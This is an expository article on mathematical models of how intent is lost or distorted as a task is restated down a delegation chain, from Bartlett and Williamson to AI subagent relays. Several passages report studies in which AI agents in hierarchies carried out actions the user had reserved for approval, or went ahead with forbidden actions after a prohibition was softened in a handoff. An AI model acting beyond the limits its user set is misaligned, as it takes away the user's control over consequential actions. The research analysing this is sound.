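# Simple formal models of how interpretive error builds up as a task is delegated down a chain

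## What happens when a task is restated layer by layer

In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in what he called serial reproduction. One person studied a story, an argument or a drawing and reproduced it. The next person saw only that reproduction and made another from it, and so on down the line. In one series, a drawing of an owl passed through eighteen copyists and ended as a recognisable cat. In written material, names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few reproductions, events changed places, and some opinions were reversed. Bartlett's participants were still often satisfied with their work, believing they had passed on everything important and dropped, at most, a few minor details.

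When a task is delegated through intermediaries, each one restates it for the next, and whoever acts at the end may never see the original. A board's decision reaches the shop floor through several grades of manager, and a user's request to an AI system may pass through a coordinating agent that divides the work among others. Several simple formal models predict how much the final version will differ from the original. Their predictions differ considerably, mostly because they assume different things about how a single intermediary changes the message.

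The same terms apply to all of these models. The principal is the person or body whose task it is, and the principal's intent is the standard of correctness. A layer is one agent in the chain that receives the task, restates it and passes it on. Delegation depth, n, is the number of restatements between the principal and the agent that acts. Interpretive error, e, is the difference between the task as a layer understands it and the task as the principal meant it. The error is therefore zero if the chain delivers exactly what the principal wants, even if what the principal wants is foolish.

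### Why the question arises for AI agents

Developers of AI agents now routinely build such chains. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, a separate instance of a language model with its own working memory. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main agent receives the user's message and writes the subagent's task prompt based on it, even when the user has named the subagent that should do the work. According to a companion guide from Anthropic, the main agent passes down only this prompt, unless the subagent is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Most subagents also receive the project's standing instructions directly, but they usually receive the user's request only as the main agent has restated it.

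Subagents can also delegate. Claude Code by default allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation, which makes n = 3 for the deepest of them, and users can change this limit. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar setting. Much longer chains exist in research systems. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran agents through a simulated university semester of 1,284 tasks. Each agent filled its working memory before the semester was over and had to hand the remaining tasks to a successor. In one version of the system, every agent had to copy its own instructions into its successor's prompt. After dozens of handovers, the prompt had lost the instructions for keeping the record of earlier work and a warning that the exam questions concerned fictional material from the lectures. An agent then answered one of the last exam questions from real-world knowledge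 and got it wrong. This is a single case that Li and colleagues picked out for analysis, but it is close to Bartlett's procedure with language models as the copyists.

One reason to accept the risk of restatement is that hierarchies can complete more tasks. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 600 office tasks, working alone, in networks of peers, and in hierarchies with one to three levels of supervisors. Each task included some actions that the user had reserved for explicit approval. Averaged over five models, the hierarchies, where agents most often act from a paraphrase, completed 97.1% of tasks, against about 86% for the other two arrangements. But they also carried out reserved actions in 11.7% of tasks, against 0.4% for a single agent and 0.7% for peers. *MASDRIFT* attributes this gap to supervisors restating the user's limits before they reach the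 agents that hold the tools. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so the figures do not isolate the effect of one more restatement.

### Misreading and failed execution

A task can go wrong at the end of a chain because the acting agent received the wrong task, or because it received the right one and carried it out badly. Interpretive error covers only the first kind of failure.

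*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of misreading from tests of language models on factual questions that need a web search. In the delegated set-up, an orchestrating model wrote a query for each question, and an executing model received only that query as context. One question asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The orchestrator, GPT-5, instead wrote a query for the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The executor returned 2015, which is correct for the song, so a more capable executor would have given the same wrong answer to the original question.

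Execution also failed often in the same experiments, for example when servers refused executors' requests to open web pages. On items where this happened, a single agent still answered about 73% correctly, while the set-up that forced delegation answered 54% correctly. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator often never learned of the refusal and so could not try another source. Delegation lowered accuracy here too, but it may have done so without any agent misunderstanding the question.

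Some failures involve both kinds of error. When asked about *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its executor to look for a film. The executor came across the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913. The restatement introduced the error, and a poor search failed to correct it. Final accuracy alone cannot separate the two errors, so any estimate of interpretive error based on it will be off by an unknown amount.

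It can be off in either direction, because a capable executor may also conceal a misreading. Xu and colleagues therefore score three things separately: whether the task was completed, whether an agent took a reserved action, and whether the instructions the executing agent received still imposed the user's restriction. In one comparison, they kept a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the lead agent and replaced only the executors with a much weaker model. The restriction was lost at least as often in the mixed hierarchy as in the all-strong one, and reserved actions rose from 1.0% of tasks to 24.9%. The lead agent's restatements lost about as much in both cases, but the strong executors had mostly refrained from acting on the damaged version. A language model judged whether restrictions were lost, and it agreed well, though not perfectly, with human raters. An error of a few points in that measure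 would not explain a gap this large.

### A list of clauses, or a point on a scale

To say how large an interpretive error is, one needs a way of writing the task down. The simple models use two.

One model treats the brief as a list of clauses, each a separate requirement such as a deadline or a prohibition. Each clause is either kept or lost at every restatement. Fidelity, written p, is the share of clauses that survive a single restatement, or equally the chance that any one of them does. Since later layers see only the latest version, a lost clause normally stays lost. The claim of exponential loss is based on this model. It appears in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), where every hop from user to tool loses a fixed share of the intent.

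An instruction can also be represented as a position on a scale, since many instructions are matters of degree: how cautious to be, how much to spend, how formal a letter should sound. A layer rarely drops such an instruction outright, but takes it to mean somewhat more or somewhat less than the principal meant. The interpretive error is the distance between the intended position and the understood one, with a plus or minus sign for the direction. Unlike lost clauses, these errors can offset each other, as when one layer shifts the instruction upwards and another shifts it downwards.

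Real instructions do not always fit either form. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied what happens to prohibitions when one AI agent hands work to another. In their leading example, a reviewer notes that an external document needs security approval, which is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent asks to send the document. A search for the word "approval" would count the clause as intact, even though it has changed from a requirement to a remark. This looks more like movement along a scale of how binding the clause is than a deletion.

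In such cases, the sensible rule is to count a clause as surviving only if the restated brief still binds the next agent as the original did. This follows from the distinction Sun and colleagues draw between information that remains available and information that still directs action. The agent's subsequent behaviour is weaker evidence of survival. When Sun and colleagues added a prompt to check authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of runs to 1.6%, although the handoffs were the same damaged ones.

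A list of surviving clauses also has no natural place for additions, and language models add a lot. In the forced-delegation tests of Stojanovska and colleagues, GPT-5 specified what kind of work a title was in up to 98% of its queries about older books. For books too recent for its training data, only 6% of such additions were correct. The song by Lord Huron was one of the incorrect ones. A list can record it only as the loss of the clause "the novel", which keeps the error count correct but doesn't show how the error came about.

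### The recursion for errors on a scale

For instructions of degree, a single equation covers the main models. Let eₖ be the interpretive error after k restatements, with e₀ = 0, so that the principal's own statement is taken as exact. Then

eₖ = a·eₖ₋₁ + b + σ·zₖ

The error that layer k passes on has three parts. The first, a·eₖ₋₁, is the error the layer received multiplied by the carry-over factor a. The second, b, is bias, the part of the layer's own error that goes in the same direction every time, as when every manager tends to make an instruction sound a little safer than it was. The third, σzₖ, is noise, where zₖ is a fresh random draw at each layer with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and σ (sigma) sets the noise's typical size.

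The carry-over factor decides what becomes of old mistakes:

- With a = 1, each layer passes on the error it received in full and adds its own.
- With a below 1 (in size, ignoring the sign), each layer undoes part of the error it received, so old errors fade as new ones arrive.
- With a above 1, each layer exaggerates the error it received.

The equation applies the same a, b and σ to every layer. It also treats the random draws as independent, which is doubtful when every layer is a copy of the same language model. It ignores the ends of the scale too, but this matters little as long as errors stay small.

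A single restatement can't show how much of a shift is bias and how much is noise. A layer that moves an instruction up by seven points may have a bias of seven, or a bias of two plus five points of noise. Relay experiments with language models can separate the two by having a layer restate the same text many times. The average shift then estimates b, and the scatter around that average estimates σ.

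### A running example

Suppose a company's board orders a review of its supplier contracts. The brief has 20 clauses, including a deadline, a list of suppliers and a ban on contacting them before the legal department agrees. It also sets a level of caution, on a scale from 0 (approve a contract after a glance) to 100 (stop and ask about every doubtful term). The board means 60. The brief passes through eight layers, and the agent that reviews the contracts works from the eighth restatement.

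| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | delegation depth: restatements between the principal and the acting agent | 8 |
| p | fidelity: share of clauses that survive one restatement | 0.95 |
| eₖ | interpretive error after k restatements | 0 at the start |
| a | carry-over factor: multiple of the incoming error that a layer passes on | differs between models |
| b | bias: the constant part of each layer's own error | 2 points |
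| σ | noise: typical size of the random part | 5 points |

With these values the first layer loses one clause of the 20 on average. For the level of caution, suppose that a = 1 and the random parts at the first three layers are +3, −6 and +4 points. The first layer's error is 2 + 3 = 5, so it understands the board to want 65. The second layer adds 2 − 6 to that error, which leaves an error of 1 and a reading of 61. The third adds 2 + 4 and arrives at 67. With the same draws, the third reading would be 65.25 if a were 0.5 and 68.4 if a were 1.2. A positive error here means too much caution. Reversing the signs of the bias and the draws would give the same distances on the other side of 60.

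Each layer in this example keeps 19 clauses in 20 and shifts the level of caution by only a few points out of 100. Someone comparing two neighbouring versions might see nothing to correct, much as Bartlett's copyists saw nothing wrong with theirs. A depth of eight is more than Claude Code allows by default but far less than in the chain that Li and colleagues describe.

The values are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and actual fidelity depends heavily on how an agent restates the task. When Sun and colleagues passed on a prohibition in its original structured form, it always survived. A light summary weakened it in 25% of cases, and what they call a normal handoff weakened it every time. Their tasks were synthetic, and each included a prohibition that got in the way of finishing the job. Such clauses are probably the most at risk, so a deadline or a supplier's name may well survive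 more often.

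## The view that each layer loses a fixed share of the intent

In the board's contract review, the first layer passes on 19 of the 20 clauses on average. If each later layer also keeps 95% of what it receives, the second passes on 18.05 and the third 17.1. After eight restatements the expected number is 13.3, so the agent that reviews the contracts works from about 66% of the brief.

The general rule comes from repeating a single step. A clause survives the first restatement with probability p. If no later layer can restore a lost clause, it reaches the third layer only by surviving the first restatement and then the second, which has probability p × p. After n restatements, then,

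expected share surviving = pⁿ

and the expected share lost is 1 − pⁿ. These are averages. If the clauses survive or disappear independently of one another, the number that arrives in the example has a standard deviation of about two, and most chains would deliver between 11 and 15 clauses. The chance that all 20 arrive is far smaller than 66%.

| Fidelity per layer (p) | Left after 3 layers | Left after 8 layers | Left after 20 layers | Layers until half is left |
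|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 73% | 43% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 66% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 0.97 | 91% | 78% | 54% | 22.8 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 92% | 82% | 69.0 |

The surviving share falls exponentially, so each layer loses less than the one before. The first layer drops one clause on average and the eighth drops 0.7 of one, because fewer remain to lose. Over short chains the curve is almost straight. At a depth of three, Claude Code's default limit, the pⁿ rule gives a loss of 14.3%, and simply adding up 5% per layer gives 15%. It would be hard to tell the two rules apart in an experiment on chains that short. At a depth of 20, the losses are 64% and 100%.

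The rule requires only that each layer work from the latest version alone and that a clause face the same risk of loss at every layer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives the same exponential form for networks of AI agents. In its chain, a single vote leans towards the right answer by some amount, and each of L communication steps multiplies that lean by a reliability factor γ. The final lean is γᴸ times the original, so it always weakens when γ is below 1. On this analysis, such a chain helps only if its intermediate steps add new evidence, for instance from tools or retrieval. When the agents pass on a quantity instead of a vote, the same framework gives a squared error that grows in proportion to the length of the chain, so the exponential form depends on the kind of content the layers pass on.

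*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates how much intent is lost along the chain from user to tool. Assuming a 3% loss per hop, five agents lose 14.1% of the original intent and ten lose 26.3%. The book treats this as an agency cost, the economist's term for what a principal loses by acting through others. The remedy it describes is to give no agent wider authority than the one before it had. This limits the damage a misinformed agent can do, but leaves the last agent with the same incomplete brief.

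### Williamson's limit on the size of firms

Economists used this rule to explain why firms do not grow without limit, long before it was applied to AI agents. If a firm can always add another layer of managers and more workers beneath them, something must eventually make the next layer unprofitable. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, proposed that the cause was loss of control, and cited Bartlett's experiments as evidence that instructions change as they are passed down.

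The model has one person at the top, and every manager supervises s subordinates (the span of control). With L levels in all, the bottom level has s^(L−1) workers. Williamson writes n for the number of levels; the letter L avoids confusion here, because delegation depth is one less, L − 1. A subordinate fulfils a share α of a superior's intentions, with α between 0 and 1. The workers at the bottom therefore fulfil α^(L−1) of the intentions at the top, and the firm's output is

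Q = θ·(αs)^(L−1)

where θ is what one fully directed worker would produce. An extra level multiplies the workforce by s but multiplies output only by αs, so output per worker falls by the factor α each time.

Costs give the model its optimum. Workers earn w₀, and pay rises by a factor β with each step up the hierarchy. If P is the price of a unit of output and r the cost of its materials, net revenue is

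(P − r)·θ·(αs)^(L−1) − w₀·(s^L − β^L)/(s − β)

Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero, and leaving out the small term β^L, gives the most profitable depth:

L* − 1 = ln[ w₀/((P − r)θ) · s/(s − β) · ln s/ln(αs) ] / ln α

Suppose each manager has five subordinates, pay rises by half with each level, and a fully directed worker's output, net of materials, is worth twice the worker's wage. With α = 0.95 the formula gives 5.9, and the best whole number is six restatements, with 15,625 workers at the bottom. With α = 0.90 the formula gives 2.6. Two restatements are then slightly more profitable than three, and the firm has 25 workers at the bottom. With α = 0.99 the best depth is about 33 restatements, and the firm would need far more workers than there are people on earth.

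The model plausibly predicts that firms can have more levels when instructions are passed down more accurately. But the size of the limit depends almost entirely on α, which the basic model takes as given. Lowering α by five percentage points reduces the predicted firm from a large company to a workshop, while at 99% there is practically no limit.

The span of control matters too, because wider spans need fewer levels. A firm with 10,000 workers needs four restatements if every manager has ten subordinates, but only two if every manager has a hundred. At 95% per layer, the deeper firm delivers 81% of the original intentions. The flatter firm does as well if its managers get 90% across to each subordinate. Williamson considered this trade-off and let α vary with the span in an extended version of the model. A developer choosing between one coordinating agent with many subagents and several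 layers with a few each faces much the same trade-off.

Williamson assumed that losses accumulate from level to level and that nothing systematically offsets them. If a manager misunderstands a tenth of the instructions, the workers below will not receive that tenth correctly by luck, and some of what the manager did understand will be lost on the way to them. This assumption is reasonable for a memo passed from hand to hand, but less so for a firm whose workers know the business and can recognise an instruction that makes no sense.

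Williamson's α is also broader than fidelity. It measures how much of a superior's intention a subordinate satisfies, so it reflects poor work and disobedience as well as misunderstanding. Williamson held that control loss would occur even if everyone had the same objectives, and would be worse if they didn't. An estimate of α from a firm's performance would therefore usually overstate the interpretive error.

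### Seventy agreements, and the reply to them

The same multiplication entered the study of public policy a few years later with *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published 1973), which follows a US Economic Development Administration programme in Oakland. In the book's calculation, a policy needs some 70 separate agreements before anything happens. If each has an independent chance p of going through, the policy succeeds with probability p⁷⁰, which is 2.8% when p is 95% and just under half when p is 99%. On such figures it is surprising that federal programmes ever work, which is roughly the point of the book's subtitle.

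The same formula applies to both cases but measures different things. One refusal stops the whole policy, so p⁷⁰ (2.8%) is the chance that the policy survives. In the contract review, pⁿ (66%) is the average share of clauses that survive, and losing one leaves the others in force. The two percentages are therefore not comparable.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that probability theory offers more than multiplication, and that its rules for alternatives and for conditional chances make success look much more likely. The tactics that follow from them are ones that officials already use. Some illustrative arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be:

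- Persistence: if an office that refuses can be asked once more, with the same 95% chance, the chance of at least one yes is 99.75%. Seventy such agreements succeed 84% of the time.
- Packaging: if officials bundle the 70 decisions into ten packages, and each package has a 95% chance, the policy succeeds 60% of the time.
- Momentum: if the first ten approvals start a bandwagon that lifts the chance of each remaining one to 99.5%, the figure is 44%.

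Bowen also suggested scaling back the policy so that it needs fewer agreements. The figures above are optimistic, since an office that has refused once may well refuse again for the same reason, and a package may face every objection that its parts would have faced. Even so, a modest departure from independent, one-off decisions is enough to overturn the pessimistic conclusion.

Only part of this carries over to a delegation chain. An official who asks again knows that the first answer was no, but a layer that leaves the deadline out of a brief usually gives no sign of it, so nobody knows to retry. Persistence therefore requires a check at each layer. According to *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), in a chain of AI agents, a check that catches a share v of a layer's errors raises the layer's success rate from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v). A check that caught half the losses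 in the contract review would raise fidelity from 95% to 97.5% per layer, and the share surviving eight layers from 66% to 82%. These eight-layer figures assume that failures are independent, which *Capability Advertisement* calls an idealisation. Without that assumption, it shows that the chance of failure along the chain is at most the sum of the chances at each layer, which is 20% for the eight layers with checks.

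A closer counterpart to packaging is a block in the brief that every layer copies whole, so that the clauses inside it no longer risk being lost separately. For example, all the prohibitions that Sun and colleagues passed on in their original structured form survived.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reads Bowen's reply as relaxing the independence assumption, and makes the more basic complaint that the probabilities in the Pressman–Wildavsky model had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case of how policies are carried out. The complaint about empirical basis applies equally to a 3% loss per hop and to the 95% in the contract review. A small change in either number makes a large difference when compounded over many steps.

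### Constant and falling hazard in AI agents

The best-known use of the rule for AI concerns task length. METR, a research organisation, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, recorded how long people needed for each, and measured how often AI agents completed them. An agent's 50% time horizon, T₅₀, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

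Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard. A hazard, in survival analysis, is the chance of failing in the next moment for something that has not failed so far. If it is the same for every minute of human work in a task, success falls exponentially with length:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

This is pⁿ with minutes in place of layers, and T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

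Under the model, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across six agents, the exponential curve fitted about as well as the log-logistic curve that METR used, with one free parameter instead of two. Ord had not yet made a formal statistical comparison and called the evidence suggestive. If the model is right, long tasks probably consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and the agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

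The people in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant hazard rate, that implies about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

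S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^κ)

With κ = 1 this is Ord's model. With κ below 1 the hazard falls with time, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model tested, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. At κ = 0.6, the hazard falls to 40% of its earlier value when the time spent on the task grows tenfold. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but κ showed no clear relation to model size.

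Ord accepted the result within weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explains that he was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He writes that a better fit alone would have proved little, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The correction matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. *On economics of ASI agents*, a forum post comparing the two models, takes an agent with a five-hour horizon and κ = 0.7. Its chance of success on a 40-hour task is 0.4% under the constant hazard and 5.1% under the falling hazard. On a 15-minute task, its chance is higher under the constant hazard, at 96.6% compared with 91.8% under the falling hazard.

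However, the data do not determine the shape of the curve. When Hamilton compared the Weibull with a logistic curve like METR's, each fitted better for seven models. According to Ord, the two curves differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which an agent is 99% reliable. METR's estimates have also changed with the modelling. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

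*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a hazard that rises over an agent's run, and advises companies to plan for lower success rates than the geometric law predicts. Its own projections are hard to reconcile with that law. It assumes an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success after 8 steps and 24% after 100, whereas the law gives about 2% after 8 steps (0.61 to the eighth power). Averaging over cases with very different reliabilities could produce such a slow decline, and similar averaging may explain Hamilton's result.

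Suppose that half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50% risk. One-hour tasks then succeed 70% of the time. If all tasks were alike, four-hour tasks would succeed 24% of the time (0.7⁴), but in this mixture they succeed 36% of the time. The hazard seems to fall as tasks get longer, although no agent improves as it works. Ord's first paper warns of this in a footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the warning precise, arguing that data like METR's cannot separate changes within a task from differences between tasks, but that repeated runs of the same task can. Until someone has done this for METR's tasks, the hazard within each may still be constant.

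METR's data concern task length, not delegation depth. A single agent can spend many hours on a task with the original request in front of it throughout, and its failures may have nothing to do with misreading. The data therefore bear on whether risks of this sort multiply at a constant rate, but they don't provide an estimate of how much intent is lost when a task is restated. The time horizons are also approximate. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that different conventions for timing people could change them by a factor of more than 1.25.

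Still, the reason for the flattening would matter in a relay. *On economics of ASI agents* argues that if agents become safer as they work, each fresh agent starts again at the high early hazard. In its 40-hour example, eight fresh agents working five hours each would all succeed only 0.4% of the time, the same as under the constant hazard, while one agent working throughout would succeed 5.1% of the time. If the flattening comes from differences between tasks, handing over doesn't lower the odds of success, since an easy task stays easy however many agents share it.

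### What the model assumes of an AI relay

Applying pⁿ to language models that restate a task for one another assumes that every layer is equally faithful. If their fidelities differ, the surviving share is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which depends on more than the average. Eight layers at 95% deliver 66% of the clauses, while seven at 99% and one at 67%, which also average 95%, deliver 62%. More importantly, nearly all of the loss in the second chain happens at one layer, where a developer can look for it. The first layer is a likely candidate because it turns a person's loosely worded request into a prompt, while later layers receive text that a model has already condensed.

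The losses also have to be independent, so that a clause that has survived so far is as likely to be lost at the next layer as it was at the first. Some clauses are probably more fragile than others. If half of them always survived and the other half survived each restatement with a probability of 90%, the first layer would still keep 95% on average. After eight layers 72% would remain, and after 20 layers 56%, compared with 36% under pⁿ. Because the fragile clauses are lost first, each layer would appear more faithful than the one before it.

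A chain of copies of a single model could be an extreme case of this. If the model always drops the ban on contacting suppliers and always keeps the other 19 clauses, its fidelity in a one-step test is 95%, and the same 19 clauses remain after eight layers or eighty. At eight layers, the fixed-share rule would overstate the loss more than sixfold, and it would not identify which clause is lost. A test of fidelity should therefore record which clauses disappear as well as how many.

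Dependence between clauses within a layer affects the rule less. If a model tends to drop either a whole paragraph or nothing, the average share that survives is the same, but individual chains vary more around it. A company that runs one such chain a year could have a surviving share far above or below 66%.

Finally, the rule assumes that no layer recovers what an earlier one has lost. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, partly supports this. If each message depends only on the one before it, no message can contain more information about the original than an earlier one did. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the theorem to AI agents that debate a question over several rounds and see only one another's outputs, and suggests that it may extend to other closed loops that never go back to the source evidence. The theorem rules out a gain in information but does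 not set the rate of loss, which could be 5% at every layer or 30% at the first and nothing afterwards. It also does not apply where a layer has another route to the original, as Claude Code's subagents do for the project's standing instructions.

A layer can also restore a lost clause without any information about the particular brief. An agent that knows contract reviews normally ban contacting suppliers might put that ban back in. In the pⁿ model, a lost clause is never restored.

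## The view that errors are random and partly cancel

By contrast, when an instruction is about how much of something is wanted, errors in reading it can cancel by chance. In the board's contract review, if the board means a caution level of 60, one layer may read it as 64, and the next may read that 64 as 59.

The simplest model of such shifts sets a = 1 and b = 0 in the recursion, which leaves only the layers' independent random errors. After n restatements, the error is their sum:

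eₙ = σ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Positive and negative errors balance out, so the average of eₙ is zero and says nothing about its usual size. The average of its square does. Squaring the bracket produces n squares, each averaging one, and a product 2·zⱼ·zₖ for every pair of layers. These products average zero, because the draws are independent and have a mean of zero. Therefore

average of eₙ² = n·σ²

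typical error = σ·√n

If σ is 5 points, the typical error after eight layers is about 14 points. If every layer erred by 5 points in the same direction, the total error would be 40 points.

| Layers (n) | Typical error if random | Error if all in one direction | Chance of ending within 5 points of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 | 68% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 10 | 52% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 20 | 38% |
| 8 | 14.1 | 40 | 28% |

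(The last column assumes random errors that follow a normal distribution.)

Depth has to quadruple for the typical error to double, so the eighth layer adds only 0.9 points. If some layers are noisier than others, the typical error is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²), and the noisiest layer has a disproportionate effect. With seven layers at 5 points and one at 20, the typical error is 24 points. Halving the noise in all seven quieter layers reduces it to 21 points, while halving the noise in the noisiest layer alone reduces it to 17.

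### One chain and the average of many

If the company ran a thousand such chains, the average level of caution at the end would be very close to 60, but about one chain in 20 would finish below 32 or above 88. A board that orders one review gets the result of a single chain, which may be far from 60.

In *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012) tested this kind of spreading with people. They showed each participant a picture of a prehistoric handaxe on a tablet and asked them to resize a second picture to match. The 200 participants formed 20 chains of ten, and each saw only the size that the previous person had chosen. A single copy was typically off by 3.4%, which by the square-root law should grow to about 11% after ten copies. The chains spread out about as much as the model predicted, but with only ten chains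 in each of two versions of the task, the experiment could have missed a moderate departure from that prediction.

In Kempe and colleagues' study of copied handaxe pictures, people's errors were proportional to the size of the picture, which makes little difference over ten copies but a large difference over hundreds. When the researchers simulated very long chains, they found that most handaxes shrink, a few become enormous, and the average size stays where it began, so the average describes almost none of the chains.

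A principal must run several chains to benefit from averaging. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) averaged a language model's answers to hard science questions over groups of up to 32 attempts. The random part of the squared error fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the systematic part stayed the same. For the contract review, four separate chains would cut the typical error from 14 points to 7. Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical for agents that act in the world, since their actions often can't be reversed. Irreversibility is less of a problem for a relay, where a developer could average the four levels of caution before the last agent opens a contract. But this works only for numerical settings, since four prose briefs have no obvious average.

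The same study provides the strongest recent evidence that language models' errors are largely random. In its experiments, a model attempted each question at least 30 times. Error common to the attempts counted as bias, and disagreement among them counted as variance. On science questions and programming tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the recursion with a = 1, a constant bias at each step would instead make variance's share shrink, because the squared error from bias grows with n² and that from noise only with n. If steps of reasoning behave like layers, the result is therefore evidence for noise over a constant bias.

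Critics have disputed how much follows from this. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to settle the conclusion. The main experiment grouped questions by how long models reasoned about them, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge also selects for difficulty. Their partial answer is that longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent, with similar accuracy. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects to the measure itself, because a model can have a high share of variance and still have a systematic error that matters. For a delegation chain, the share is also less useful than the sizes of σ and b, and it was measured in single agents that did not restate anything for another agent.

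### Why a random walk can look like exponential loss

The contract brief has one level of caution, but most briefs contain many matters of degree. A chain with a single setting can end close to where it began by luck. When there are a hundred independent settings, each with the same noise, good luck on some offsets bad luck on others, so nearly every chain has a typical error of 12 to 16 points per setting after eight layers. Levy (2020), in *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions*, proves the general result: when steps of known length point in independent random directions in a space of many dimensions, the total distance is almost certainly close to the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. The errors still partly cancel, so the distance grows more slowly than the number of steps, but hardly any chain returns to the target.

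This matters for measuring drift, which many researchers do with an embedding model. The model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, which defines a direction in a space with that many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar directions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

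Suppose that each restatement turns the meaning by an angle δ, in a direction chosen at random. If uₖ is the direction after k restatements,

uₖ = cos δ·uₖ₋₁ + sin δ·wₖ

where wₖ is a random direction at right angles to uₖ₋₁. The similarity with the original is the dot product of uₖ and u₀. All perpendicular directions are equally likely, so on average the second term contributes nothing to it, and each layer multiplies the expected similarity by cos δ. After n layers,

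expected cosine similarity = (cos δ)ⁿ

If each layer adds a turn of about 18 degrees (cos δ = 0.95), the similarity after eight layers is 0.66. *Isotropic Multiple Scattering Processes on Hyperspheres* (Le Bihan, Chatelain and Manton, 2014) shows that the average cosines still multiply when the turns vary randomly in size.

The result has the same form as pⁿ, and here it equals the share of clauses that survives eight layers at 95% fidelity, although this process is a random walk. A similarity of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of 48 degrees, close to the 51 degrees given by the square-root law (18.2 × √8). Levy notes that the two laws agree for small angles, because cos δ is then close to 1 − δ²/2. Over long chains, the angle levels off near 90 degrees, since almost all directions in such a space are nearly at right angles to any given one.

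An exponential decline in similarity is therefore weak evidence that each layer drops a fixed share of the content. The same score could come from a brief that has lost a third of its clauses or from one that still has all 20, each somewhat altered. Checking the clauses one by one would show which had happened.

Published scores also follow different conventions. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) defines drift as one minus the cosine similarity, and *SAHOO* (2026) halves that figure, so the same eight layers would score 0.34 on one measure and 0.17 on the other. Estimating a rate of decay also requires a long series of measurements. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) fitted an exponential curve with a constant floor to the similarity between average embeddings of agents' posts at different times. The best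 estimates of the decay time were between 166 and 193 hours, but they were too uncertain to be useful because the comparisons spanned only about 92 hours, roughly half of one decay time.

### A martingale bound for tool-using agents

A square-root result also appears in work on agents that call external tools, but it does not describe the growth of the error itself. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) study one agent that makes T calls in sequence through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. They give each response a distortion score between 0 and 1, which combines missing or wrong facts with embedding distance from the ideal answer. The cumulative distortion, D(T), is the sum of the T scores.

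The main assumption is that the influence of any one response fades. If two runs agree up to some call and then diverge, their scores k calls later must differ by at most α·(βB)^(k−2), for k ≥ 2. Here α is at most 1, β is the rate at which influence decays, B is the largest number of later queries one response can directly affect, and βB must be below 1.

The proof follows the best available forecast of D(T) as the calls come in. Such a forecast is a martingale, a sequence whose next value is on average equal to its present one, because a good forecast already includes any revision that one could predict. Under the fading assumption, no single call can move the forecast by more than 1 + C, where C = α/(1 − βB). Azuma's inequality, a standard theorem about martingales with bounded steps, then gives

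D(T) ≤ expected D(T) + (1 + C)·√(2T·ln(1/η))

with probability at least 1 − η. So the total itself may grow in proportion to T, and only the deviation from its expected value is of order √T.

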